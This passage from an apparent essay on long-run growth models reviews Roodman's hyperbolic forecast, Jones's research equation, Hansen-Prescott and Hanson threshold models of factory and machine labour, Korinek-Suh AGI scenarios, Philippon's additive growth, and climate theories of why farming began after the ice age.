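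Roodman applied the feedback idea to world product instead of population, and let chance play a part. The paper dates from June 2020, so its data stop in 2019, although it reached a preprint server only in 2026. Roodman's equation for the change in world product Y over a short time dt is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. The second is a constant drift, such as the slow loss of knowledge or equipment. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. The shocks accumulate, so an epidemic that delays one invention also delays everything that would have followed from it.

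The important parameter B, the scale effect, determines how much a larger economy raises its own growth rate. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as it is to population in Kremer's simple model. Any value above 0 allows output to reach infinity at a finite date.

Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the last. When the fitted model is run from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data give median dates from 2041 to 2060. When Roodman fitted the same equation to population alone, the median moved to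 2175, probably because of the worldwide fall in fertility.

Most observations of world product lie close to the middle of the range that the model predicts for them. However, the errors follow a pattern, whereas they would be independent of one another if the equation were right. Output was progressively higher relative to the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and progressively lower from 1960 onwards. The equation therefore fails to account for both the speed of industrialisation and the lack of acceleration since.

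The second error, which matters a great deal for the forecast, is that the model uses only the size of the economy in 2019 and ignores how fast it was growing. Without the shocks and the tiny drift, an economy on this curve grows at 1/(B × years remaining). With B at 0.55 and 28 years to go, that is 6.5% a year, but world product grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, the same formula puts the infinity around 2070. The 2047 date requires an acceleration that should have been well under way by 2019 but was not.

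Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. In one simulation, economic activity uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse that takes output to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, which is much easier to accept than the date the model gives for infinite output.

### How good is the evidence for a hyperbola?

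Ben Garfinkel doubted that the historical data could support a hyperbolic curve. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Researchers typically estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of recent foragers. Such estimates rise as people spread to new continents, even if technology does not improve. Roodman found what looks like a clear error in one of them, the half a million early humans that Hanson used to fit the foraging mode. Multiplying the area and density in the original source gives 9.65 million.

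Garfinkel also fitted the growth rate of population to a power of its level, using only data up to 1700. The estimated power was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. Garfinkel did not rely on this result because the data were too poor to support either side. Radiocarbon dates, another rough guide to past population, seemed to show separate bursts of growth in different regions when intensive farming began there. Part of the rise after 1500 may have been a one-time gain from maize and potatoes, which Europeans brought back from the Americas.

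More recent curve fitting gives Garfinkel some support. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years, then gradually accelerated, and grew hyperbolically only from about 1693. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, extrapolates the hyperbolic growth to infinity in 2030. If the 1693 date is right, the hyperbola fits less than three centuries of growth, rather than the two thousand years of the 1960 fit.

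Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to size (a B of 1), although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel's range for population very nearly reaches Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world product. Roodman also defended Kremer's statistics. Any curve fits history if its author can treat every deviation as noise, so a serious test has to specify how the errors should behave, and Kremer had checked this.

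Paul Christiano offered a simpler argument. World product grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1. In Roodman's series it grew only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up long before industrialization.

This depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. A database that climate modellers use puts a 75% margin of error either way on population estimates for that date. If output was 75% higher than in Roodman's series, the two numbers become roughly 500 and 90, so growth still accelerated, but by much less. Garfinkel could also reply that a few fast centuries might explain the rise after AD 1. The evidence for some acceleration before industry seems good compared with the alternatives, but the evidence for a smooth curve is weak, and a forecast that extends the curve depends on it being smooth.

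### When output no longer changes population

In 1992 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general research equation, which Kremer also considers:

dA/dt = q · L · A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and the exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries make the search easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Kremer's simple model sets φ to 1. Jones thought this value was arbitrary and hard to reconcile with the decades after 1945, when population rose but productivity growth did not.

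To find the long-run growth rate when φ is below 1, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = q · L / A^(1−φ)

This can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, set from outside, then n must equal (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Therefore

long-run growth rate of A = n / (1−φ)

Economists call this model semi-endogenous because people inside the model make the discoveries, but their number grows at a rate set outside it. If φ is a half and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. According to Roodman, a study of American research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a much lower φ of −2.1. At that value, technology grows by only 1.3% a year even if the number of researchers grows by 4%. A one-time, permanent doubling of the number of researchers would eventually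 make technology 25% better than it would otherwise have been, but would not change its long-run growth rate, just as a higher saving rate does not change long-run growth in the Solow-Swan model.

It is mainly the missing feedback, and not the lower φ, that makes growth steady. Put Jones's research equation into Kremer's farming economy, where better technology supports more people, and the growth rate of population becomes proportional to

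P^(1 − γ·(1−φ))

When γ is a third and φ is 0, the exponent is two-thirds, so population still reaches infinity at a finite date. With the same γ, it does so unless φ is −2 or lower. For any φ between −2 and 1, the same equation therefore gives an explosion if output determines population, but steady growth if population grows at a constant rate set outside the model.

Population will probably not keep growing, however. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak in the 2080s. If technology is growing by 1% a year, φ is −2.1, and the number of researchers then stops rising, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Each discovery makes the next one harder, and there are no extra researchers to compensate. Technology growth halves in about 32 years and falls to 0.24% a year after a century. By then technology is 58% better than at the start, compared with 170% better if growth had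 stayed at 1%.

A shrinking research workforce is worse. If it falls at rate d while technology initially grows at rate g, the technology level can never exceed

A0 · (1 + (1−φ)·g/d)^(1/(1−φ))

With the same numbers and Japan's 0.77% annual decline, the ceiling is 68% above the starting level, however long people keep trying.

The research workforce can grow for a long time without population growth, because a larger share of people can become researchers. A tenfold increase in that share would allow 4% annual growth for 58 years. But the share can't rise above 100%, so this only postpones the slowdown.

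### If AI systems count as researchers

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that slower population growth broke the feedback loop between population and technology, and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. If AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, whether they restore the loop depends on what determines the number of these systems.

If the number of AI researchers grows because computers keep getting cheaper for reasons outside the model, Jones's formula still applies, with a higher n (the growth rate of the research workforce). When φ is −2.1, a research workforce that grows by 30% a year produces technology growth of about 10% a year. That would be a dramatic acceleration, but growth would then stay at the new rate, and it would fade if computers stopped getting cheaper.

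If companies instead spend a fixed share of output on AI researchers at a constant price, the feedback returns. If humans still do all other work, and ignoring capital, output and the number of researchers both rise in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ. Growth explodes if φ is above zero and slows down if it is below. With φ at −2.1, growth would slow down even though companies could keep buying more researchers.

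The result changes again if AI can also do ordinary work, because output can then buy more of nearly everything that production needs. Roodman's equations cover such an economy, in which the only fixed input is natural resources, with a weight of a tenth. Past a minimum size, this economy tends to explode unless the exponent on technology is below about −9. The comparable estimate for the United States between 1930 and 2015 is −3. The difficulty of finding new ideas would therefore matter less than how much of the economy's work AI could do.

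### Two centuries of steady growth

Both the Solow-Swan model and Jones's model produce steady growth because they include a driver that grows steadily by assumption. Roodman argues that steady growth therefore needs explaining. The obvious reply is that American income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, or nearly five doublings, which is a long time for steady growth to last by accident.

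But population growth, which should explain the steady growth of American income, has not been steady. In the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. World population may be the better measure, since countries use one another's inventions. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich largely because it can use technology invented elsewhere. World population growth rose from about 0.6% a year in the early nineteenth century to 2% in the 1960s, and has since fallen to about 1%. American income growth did not follow either pattern. Since population growth was not constant, it cannot be the reason income growth was. These figures do not refute Jones's result, because it is about the long run and adjustment takes decades.

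If φ is −2.1 and technology accounts for all of the 1.7%, the research workforce has to grow by more than 5% a year, far faster than any population grows. A rising share of people doing research may have made up the difference. Growth would then be steady only temporarily, while the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, and it could end without any earlier sign in the income figures.

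Roodman is right that the steady record is weak evidence about the next century, but this doesn't mean that growth will accelerate. Explosive growth in these models requires output to increase the inputs that produce it, and since the 1960s rising incomes have gone with slower population growth. Unless AI or something else makes output increase those inputs again, a model driven by population forecasts a slowdown. Roodman suggests that the steady period could be either a pause of a century or so in a long acceleration or the beginning of slower growth.

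## A steady outside trend that crosses a threshold

Growth can also speed up without any feedback when a steadily improving method of production crosses the threshold at which it is cheap enough to replace an old one. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) uses this idea to explain the industrial revolution.

### Farms and factories

In Hansen and Prescott's model, people can make the same good in two ways. Farms use capital K, labour L and land X, while factories need only capital and labour:

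Y_farm = A_farm · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · X^0.3

Y_factory = A_factory · K^0.4 · L^0.6

Both technology levels grow at constant rates set outside the model, 0.09% a year for farms and 1.2% a year for factories. Both methods are available from the start, but a factory in the Middle Ages would have lost money.

If w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, a factory makes a profit when

A_factory > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

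The right side is what it would cost to make one unit of output in a factory with a technology level of 1. Population keeps this cost constant. As in Kremer's model, better farming leads to more people rather than richer people, so wages and the return on capital stay where they are. Factory technology keeps rising, so it must eventually pass the threshold, and the waiting time is

t = ln(threshold / A_factory today) / 0.012

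The switch is 58 years away if factory technology is at half the threshold, and about 190 years away if it is at a tenth.

This formula does not include the size of the economy. A country with half as much land would have half as many people earning the same wages, and it would switch in the same year. If a new growth mode needed a minimum economic scale, as Hanson suggested, the smaller country would switch later.

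Once factories become profitable, land no longer limits income. Growth in output per worker rises from zero to 2% a year, although neither technology is improving any faster than before. The transition takes three generations of 35 years, after which farms use less than 1% of the economy's capital and labour.

Hansen and Prescott prove that the switch is inevitable as long as factory technology keeps improving. The weakest part of the model is its assumption that this technology improves for centuries while nobody runs a factory. If factories get better mainly through practice, an unused method never becomes profitable. Hansen and Prescott also suggest that government policy could keep factory productivity low, which might explain why the industrial revolution came first to England and not to China, even though people in China may have had more useful knowledge.

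Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the model to English data from 1245 to 1845. The productivity of factory technology can't be measured before anyone uses it, so they chose a path for it that first makes factories profitable in 1745, which makes that date an assumption rather than a result. Growth along this path also speeds up, from 10% every 25 years until 1870 to 27% every 25 years from 1895, so part of the acceleration comes from the path itself.

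Hansen and colleagues could still test whether the date depends on farming. In the data, farm productivity peaked around 1445 and then fell a long way. When they let it keep growing slowly instead, factories still became profitable in 1745, though the model moves in 25-year steps and would miss a small shift. More productive farms made factories less competitive for a while, but over three centuries population growth brought incomes back to their old level. A jump in farm productivity shortly before 1745 could have delayed the switch, because population would not have had time to catch up.

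### When machines can do a worker's job

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a similar model of a possible future acceleration by adding computers to the Solow-Swan model. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where M is ordinary computers, which help people work, and K is all other capital. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machines U that are intelligent enough to replace them:

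L = H + U

The three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling all these inputs less than doubles output, as would happen if land or some other resource were scarce. The human population, the general technology level A, and the price of computers P follow paths set outside the model. Intelligent machines cost the same as ordinary computers.

The owner of a machine has to earn interest on its price and also make up for its loss of value as newer machines get cheaper. If I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which prices fall, the machine must earn (I + p)·P a year. When prices halve every two years, p is about 35%, so at an interest rate of 5% a machine has to earn 40% of its price each year. Employers start replacing people when the human wage reaches that amount:

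w = (I + p) · P

Until then, nobody buys intelligent machines, even though anyone could. After that, competition from machines holds human wages down to the cost of a machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

To find the growth rate g on either side of the crossing, add up the growth of each input multiplied by its exponent. Ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Spending on computers also grows as fast as output, but since each computer keeps getting cheaper, their number grows at g + p. Human labour grows with population, at rate n. If the general technology level grows at rate a, then before the crossing

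g = a + α·n + β·g + γ·(g + p)

Long after the crossing, nearly all workers are machines, and their number also grows at g + p:

g = a + α·(g + p) + β·g + γ·(g + p)

Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Solving the equation for the period before the crossing gives

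g = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and for the period after it

g = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 45%

World product then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. None of the outside trends has changed pace. Growth is faster because companies can now buy new workers, which raises the growth of the labour supply from 1.5% a year to about 80%.

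Wages had been rising by 2.8% a year, and now they halve every two years. People could still become much richer if they keep a constant share of the economy's capital, but anyone who lives only on wages would become poorer.

Hanson describes these numbers as conservative, mainly because technology keeps improving at its outside rate however fast the economy grows. The diminishing returns also hold growth down. If all three exponents are a fifth larger, and general technology grows enough more slowly to keep growth before the crossing the same, the new doubling time is less than six months. But the model also assumes that the economy can build any amount of capital instantly and that none of it wears out, which pushes growth up. The 45% is best taken as a rough indication of how large the change could be.

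The wage forecast is more sensitive to assumptions than the growth forecast. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that a fifth of labour's weight stays with people, world product doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages then rise along with output, by almost 30% a year, instead of falling.

### Working out the date

If machine labour costs R times as much as human labour, the time until the crossing is

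t = ln R / (p + growth rate of wages)

For example, if machine labour costs 1,000 times as much, its price halves every two years and wages grow by 2.8% a year, then

t = 6.91 / (0.347 + 0.028) = 18.4 years

| Machine labour now costs | Price halves every 2 years, wages grow 2.8% | Price halves every 2 years, wages flat | Price halves every 3 years, wages grow 2.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times human labour | 12 years | 13 years | 18 years |
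| 1,000 times | 18 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 10,000 times | 25 years | 27 years | 36 years |

Economic growth barely affects when the trend crosses the threshold. If the world economy stopped growing today and wages stayed flat, the crossing would come after 20 years instead of 18.

Misjudging the starting cost by a factor of ten also moves the date by only about six years. The speed of the price decline matters more, and so does choosing the right price. Machine labour needs hardware, but it also needs software that someone has to make good enough for the job. Hanson noted that, on long-standing trends, cheap computers would match the power of the human brain around 2025, a date favoured by people who thought hardware was the limiting factor. World product was not doubling every year or two by then, so the hardware trend alone was a poor guide.

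### If use makes computers cheaper

So far, computers have become cheaper without anyone having to build or use them. Hanson also tried a version in which both technology and computer prices improve through experience:

A ∝ (all output so far)^φ

P ∝ (all use of computers so far)^(−ψ)

The price equation closely resembles Wright's law, the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced. With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, this version again produces 4.3% growth and prices that halve every two years, so someone looking only at steady growth before the crossing could not tell the two versions apart.

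The outside-trend and learning-by-doing models give very different results once machines start to replace people. If machines take over a small part of labour's role, labour's exponent might fall from 0.25 to 0.241 and the exponent on computers rise by the same amount. The doubling time of world product would then fall from 16 years to 14 with outside trends, but to 13 months with learning by doing. If labour's exponent falls to 0.24, growth no longer has a steady rate and keeps accelerating.

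The reason is visible in the formula for growth in the learning version:

g = α·n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

With the original numbers, the denominator is only about 0.087. Because ψ is close to 1, moving 0.001 from labour to computers lowers the denominator by about 0.009. After nine such steps it is below 0.006, and a tenth makes it negative.

A model this close to a tipping point gives unreliable numbers. Lowering φ by just 0.01 would reduce growth before the change from 4.3% to 3.9%, a difference that would be hard to notice in real data, but it would lengthen the 13 months to three years. The formula also gives only the eventual growth rate. The economy would need time to reach it, because new experience has to outweigh what people learned over previous decades.

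Still, the comparison shows how much depends on whether the price trend comes from outside. If learning contributes to the fall in prices, its pace also depends on how many computers people buy and use. A slump in buying and use would then slow the fall and delay the crossing.

### How different are the jobs?

Assuming that machines can suddenly do every job at a single price makes the change look too abrupt. Hanson therefore also considered a range of jobs in which people's advantage over computers varies. Computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then those where it is larger.

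In one example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the range as in the job a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. If it grew by only 2.8% a year, the change would take about six years. But if the human advantage differed by a factor of a thousand instead of three, the change would take about 21 years. The same price trend can therefore produce a sudden acceleration or a slow one, depending on how much the human advantage varies between jobs.

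*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task humans can. Its model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. An automation index tracks the most complex tasks machines can handle. The index rises at a constant percentage rate set outside the model, like Moore's law.

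In the business-as-usual scenario, there are always harder tasks left to automate. Task complexity follows a power law, so the share of tasks more complex than the index I is proportional to I^(−λ). If the index grows at rate g, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at the constant rate λ·g. Korinek and Suh set this rate at 1% a year, and output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely.

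The result is very different if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, which is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. The index passes that limit on a particular date, and machines can then do every task. This date is an input, as 1745 was in the English example. Korinek and Suh chose distributions that put it 20 years away in one scenario and 5 in another, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth eventually rises to 18% a year in both scenarios.

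The 18% also comes fairly directly from assumptions. Once machines can do everything, output is proportional to capital plus labour, and capital soon dominates. The growth rate is then what capital produces, minus wear and tear and people's impatience to consume, divided by a number that measures their reluctance to postpone consumption:

(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, and choices like the value used for capital's output help explain why.

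Wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. In the version where harder tasks always remain, long-run wage growth is twice the rate of automation as long as people lose no more than 9% of their remaining tasks each year. Above 9%, faster automation slows wage growth, and at 18% or more wages eventually stop growing. In both scenarios with full automation, wages collapse before machines can do the last task. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages begin to recover after about nine years.

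When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, with a weight of 10% in production, growth eventually stops, and wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Hanson's model also has diminishing returns, but its economy keeps growing because technology improves and computers get cheaper, both trends set outside the model.

### Is the outside trend steady?

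Most of these models assume that technology improves by a constant percentage each year. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that a country's overall productivity instead rises by a constant amount. If we set American productivity in 1947 to 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% roughly 40 years later, when productivity had doubled.

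Exponential and straight-line growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades. Philippon therefore fitted both models to productivity data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast productivity from 1984 to 2019. The straight-line forecast came close, while the exponential forecast was much too high. In a comparison of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the straight-line model's. Even in Taiwan, where productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, growth was close to a straight line.

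Philippon then tested this more formally with Callum Jones and David López-Salido. They started with a 90% weight on the exponential model and adjusted it according to how well each model forecast American productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 almost all the weight was on the linear model, in which productivity grows by constant amounts. The years from 1909 to 1949, which Solow had used, would hardly have changed the weights, so the exponential assumption was reasonable at the time. The linear model also did better in nearly all the other countries, though Ireland is an exception on one measure and Greece on another. The evidence from China is ambiguous.

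When productivity rises by constant amounts, income per head rises by larger and larger amounts because people also accumulate capital, but its growth rate still gradually falls towards zero. If population stays constant, American output grows by 59% between 2020 and 2060 in Philippon's straight-line forecast and doubles in the exponential forecast.

The difference can be much larger for a threshold crossing. Suppose a technology has to become ten times better before anyone adopts it. This takes 93 years if it improves by 2.5% a year, but 360 years if it improves each year by 2.5% of its starting level.

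This doesn't necessarily undermine Hanson's forecast, because Philippon's evidence is about the productivity of whole economies, not computers. Even with no general technological progress, growth after Hanson's crossing would be 41% a year instead of 45%. The forecast depends more on computer prices continuing to halve, and Philippon is less definite about that. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, but this has taken more and more research effort. Philippon concludes that progress in chips is probably better than linear but worse than exponential.

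The size of the yearly increase has also changed a few times:

| Start of the new trend | Yearly increase, as a share of productivity at the time |
|---|---|
| About 1650 | 0.35% |
| About 1830 | 0.82% |
| About 1930 | 3.26% |

The 1650 and 1830 figures are for Britain, and the 1930 figure is for the United States. Philippon links the last two changes to technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity. The American break came between the late 1920s and the Second World War, several decades after the main inventions in electricity and engines. This delay fits a threshold crossing, in which a technology improves for a long time before it changes the growth of the whole economy. But it also fits a burst of follow-on inventions in the 1930s, and data on total productivity cannot separate the two explanations.

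The earlier breaks are less certain. Philippon had no direct estimates of British productivity before 1890, so he used income per head instead, assuming that people always worked the same hours. But they probably worked more after 1650 as cottage industries spread, so some of the later growth may not have come from better technology.

Philippon combines the constant increases and the breaks in a model where a new trend has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting each year. That implies an 18% to 33% chance of a break within 40 years. These odds are based on three events in less than four centuries, only one more than the two transitions used in the doubling count. The breaks are also smaller than the accelerations in the threshold models. The largest raised American productivity growth from about 1% a year to 3.3%, while the growth rate in Hanson's model rises tenfold.

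## Climate and energy as drivers of farming and industry

In the threshold models, a steady outside trend eventually makes a new way of producing worthwhile. Researchers have proposed more specific outside causes for the two historical accelerations. A change in climate may have made farming possible, and coal may have freed industry from its dependence on land.

### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

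People much like us lived through some 30,000 years of the last ice age without taking up farming anywhere. After the ice age ended, about 11,600 years ago, people on several continents started farming independently. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the climate made farming impossible during the ice age but allowed it in the Holocene, the warm period since, when it was bound to take over in the long run. Farming supports more people on the same land, so farmers gradually displaced or absorbed neighbouring hunter-gatherers.

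Richerson and colleagues blame the ice age's unstable climate, more than its cold, for the absence of farming. Greenland's ice records temperature and dust at a resolution of about ten years, and both varied far more in the ice age than they have since. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C then, compared with 2°C in the Holocene. Even now, bad weather destroys roughly 10% of a country's crops. They suggest that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade in the ice age. A store of grain that feeds people through a winter would not last through several bad years in a row.

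Farming also takes a long time to develop. People have to find plants that together make up a balanced diet, learn to deal with the toxins in them, and reorganise their year around them. In one fast case, in the hills of Iraq, people took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary hunting and gathering to a farming village. The ice-age climate often changed drastically within a thousand years, so a promising plant would have failed or shifted its range before anyone could build a way of life on it.

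The air during the ice age also contained less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene. In this range, plants grow less when carbon dioxide is lower. They also lose more water, which would have done more harm because the climate was dry.

Richerson and colleagues cannot tell which of these obstacles mattered most, but one cold spell helps to distinguish their effects. From about 14,500 years ago, during a warm interval, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean lived in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When near-glacial conditions returned, some 12,900 years ago, they went back to moving around in search of food. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants once the climate settled, about 1,300 years later. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so a shortage of it cannot explain why the Natufians gave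 up village life.

Some archaeologists instead think that hardship during the cold spell drove the Natufians to plant crops for the first time. They may be right about the Natufians, but the ice age had about 15 similar reversals, and none of the others led to farming.

### Separate origins at similar dates

Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins of farming, seven of them fairly well understood. In each of those seven regions, people domesticated different local plants and had no farming neighbours at the time. These separate origins make the timing of farming less likely to be a coincidence than if it had started only once and then spread.

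| Region | What people were growing | Years ago | Years after the ice age ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near East | Wheat and barley | 11,500 | 100 |
| Mexico and Central America | Squash | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| North China | Millet, in an already advanced system | 8,500 | 3,100 at most |
| Mexico and Central America | Maize | 6,200 | 5,400 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, squash and marsh elder | 6,000 | 5,600 |

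These dates are close together by the standards of prehistory. If farming had been equally likely to start at any time in the last 41,600 years, 30,000 of which belong to the ice age, the chance that all seven well-understood origins would fall after the ice age would be about 1 in 7,600.

But if the chance of inventing farming had doubled every 5,000 years, perhaps because people were slowly learning more about plants, the figure would be about 1 in 5. So the clustering is good evidence against a constant chance, but not against a rising one. However, gradual learning would explain the clustering only if it had proceeded at much the same pace on continents that had no contact with each other, whereas the end of the ice age affected all of them.

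The dates are far apart, however, by the standards of recorded history. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and relied heavily on plants 11,000 years ago, but Japan had no sophisticated farming until rice arrived from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. Native Californians, who lived in an environment much like the Near East's, had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. A shared outside cause can explain why nobody started earlier, but not most of the later variation in timing.

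### Could population or knowledge have set the date?

In the 1970s the archaeologist Mark Cohen argued that people slowly filled the world until shortages forced them to farm. Richerson and colleagues object that populations grow much too fast for this. If N is the population and K is the largest population the land can support, then in the standard logistic model

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Growing from a fraction a of K to a fraction b takes

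t = (1/r) · ln( b·(1 − a) / (a·(1 − b)) )

Even if r is only 1% a year, a population goes from 1% to 99% of what the land can support in about 920 years. Ten thousand people could grow to fill the Old World, at one person per square kilometre, in about 1,400 years. Shortages should therefore have been common throughout the ice age, and if they were enough to cause farming, it should have started tens of thousands of years earlier. Cohen's account also implies growing hardship just before farming began, and archaeologists have found no systematic sign of that.

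This argument does not affect Kremer's model, in which people advance technology by inventing things, not by going hungry. But by Kremer's own figures, population before 10,000 BC was growing by less than 1% every thousand years, too slowly to explain why farming began when it did.

The other rival explanation is accumulated knowledge. The archaeologist Robert Braidwood thought that people had to become familiar with plants before they could live on them, which implies that farming should arrive some fixed time after modern humans do. This learning was surely necessary. But if 4,000 years were enough in the Near East, it is hard to see why the previous 30,000 years brought people almost no closer to farming, especially since they had the basic tools for processing plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene.

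The climate hypothesis holds only if learning was too slow to produce farming between two ice-age climate swings, but fast enough that 30,000 years of stable climate would have been more than enough. The Holocene record fits this requirement, since within 10,000 years people had developed either farming or intensive plant gathering everywhere except in the coldest regions with the fewest plants.

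### Measuring the effect of climate

A weakness of this hypothesis is that people had lived near the equator for tens of thousands of years, in climates similar to those in which others later farmed, without inventing farming. Matranga (2024) raises this objection in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* and proposes that more extreme seasons were the driver instead. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt had increased the difference in sunlight between summer and winter, and by 12,000 years ago this difference was larger in the Northern Hemisphere than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. People could not have influenced these changes, which makes them a very clear example of an external driver.

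In Matranga's model, a band of foragers can live on a hill that yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December. In December they can also move to a valley, which then yields 1 − σ + γ. The number σ measures how seasonal the climate is, and γ measures how much moving helps. If the band instead settles on the hill and stores food, it eats 1 unit in each month. Assuming that people care about proportional changes in how much they eat, settling is better when

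(1 + σ) · (1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ is 0.1, the band settles once σ passes 0.37. At that point nomads eat 1.37 units in July and only 0.73 in December. Settlers get 5% less food over the year but avoid the hungry winter. They are not yet farmers, but they stay in one place and store seed, which makes farming much easier to invent. Here too, a gradual rise in seasonality changes behaviour abruptly once it crosses a threshold.

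Matranga tested the idea with a simulation of the world's climate over the past 22,000 years, divided into large grid squares, and estimates of when people in each square first farmed. Among the 587 squares that were warm and wet enough, an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier in the preferred version of the analysis, although the article's introduction gives 1,000. People were also more likely to invent farming independently in more seasonal squares. The chance of this happening in any 500-year period is about 1 in 2,600 in a square with average seasonality, and about 1 in 700 if the difference between summer and winter is 8°C larger.

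These estimates of invention rest on only seven events and are fragile. When Matranga leaves out places that never took up farming, the effect of seasonality on invention is no longer statistically significant. In the data on when people adopted farming, comparing only nearby squares shifts the effect from temperature to rainfall.

The theory also predicts that people settled and stored food before they farmed. Matranga checked four predictions of this kind in each of the seven regions, and 22 of the 28 held. In Mexico, though, people grew crops first and settled later.

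Skeletons provide more direct support. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley were on average 165 cm tall, and their bones had 11 of the lines that form when a child's growth stops and restarts. The farmers who followed were about 3 cm shorter but had only four such lines. We would expect this if people gave up some food for a steadier supply.

Ashraf and Michalopoulos (2013), in *Climatic Fluctuations and the Diffusion of Agriculture*, look at variation in temperature over time. In their theory, moderate shocks push foragers to try new plants and tools, and what they learn helps them take up farming when it reaches them. A very stable climate gives them no reason to experiment, while extreme shocks destroy the food supply. If V is the standard deviation of monthly temperature in °C, their basic estimate for 97 countries is

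thousands of years since farming began = 1.292 · V − 0.079 · V² + other factors

Farming starts earliest when V is about 8.2 degrees. A difference of one degree in either direction delays it by only 79 years, but a difference of 2.7 degrees, which is typical between countries, delays it by 574. The same hump-shaped pattern appears among 750 early farming sites in Europe and the Middle East, where a one-degree difference from the best level delays farming by about 50 years.

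Monthly temperatures vary mostly because summer is warmer than winter, so this measure mixes unexpected variation with ordinary seasons. Ashraf and Michalopoulos therefore also measured how much each season's temperature varied from year to year, and still found a hump-shaped relationship with how early farming began. If springs in the Republic of Congo varied as much as they do in Greece, farming would have begun there 1,125 years earlier. Matranga later included both seasonality and year-to-year variation in an analysis of the 750 sites. Seasonality kept its effect in nearly every version, and both probably mattered.

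The more serious problem is that Ashraf and Michalopoulos use temperatures from 1901 to 2000 in place of prehistoric ones. They show that the differences between countries were almost the same from 1500 to 1900 as in the 20th century, but both periods belong to the stable Holocene. And if those differences have hardly changed since prehistory, they can explain why one country took up farming before another, but not why anyone started 11,500 years ago, whereas Matranga's driver did change at about that time.

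### Coal and the limits of land

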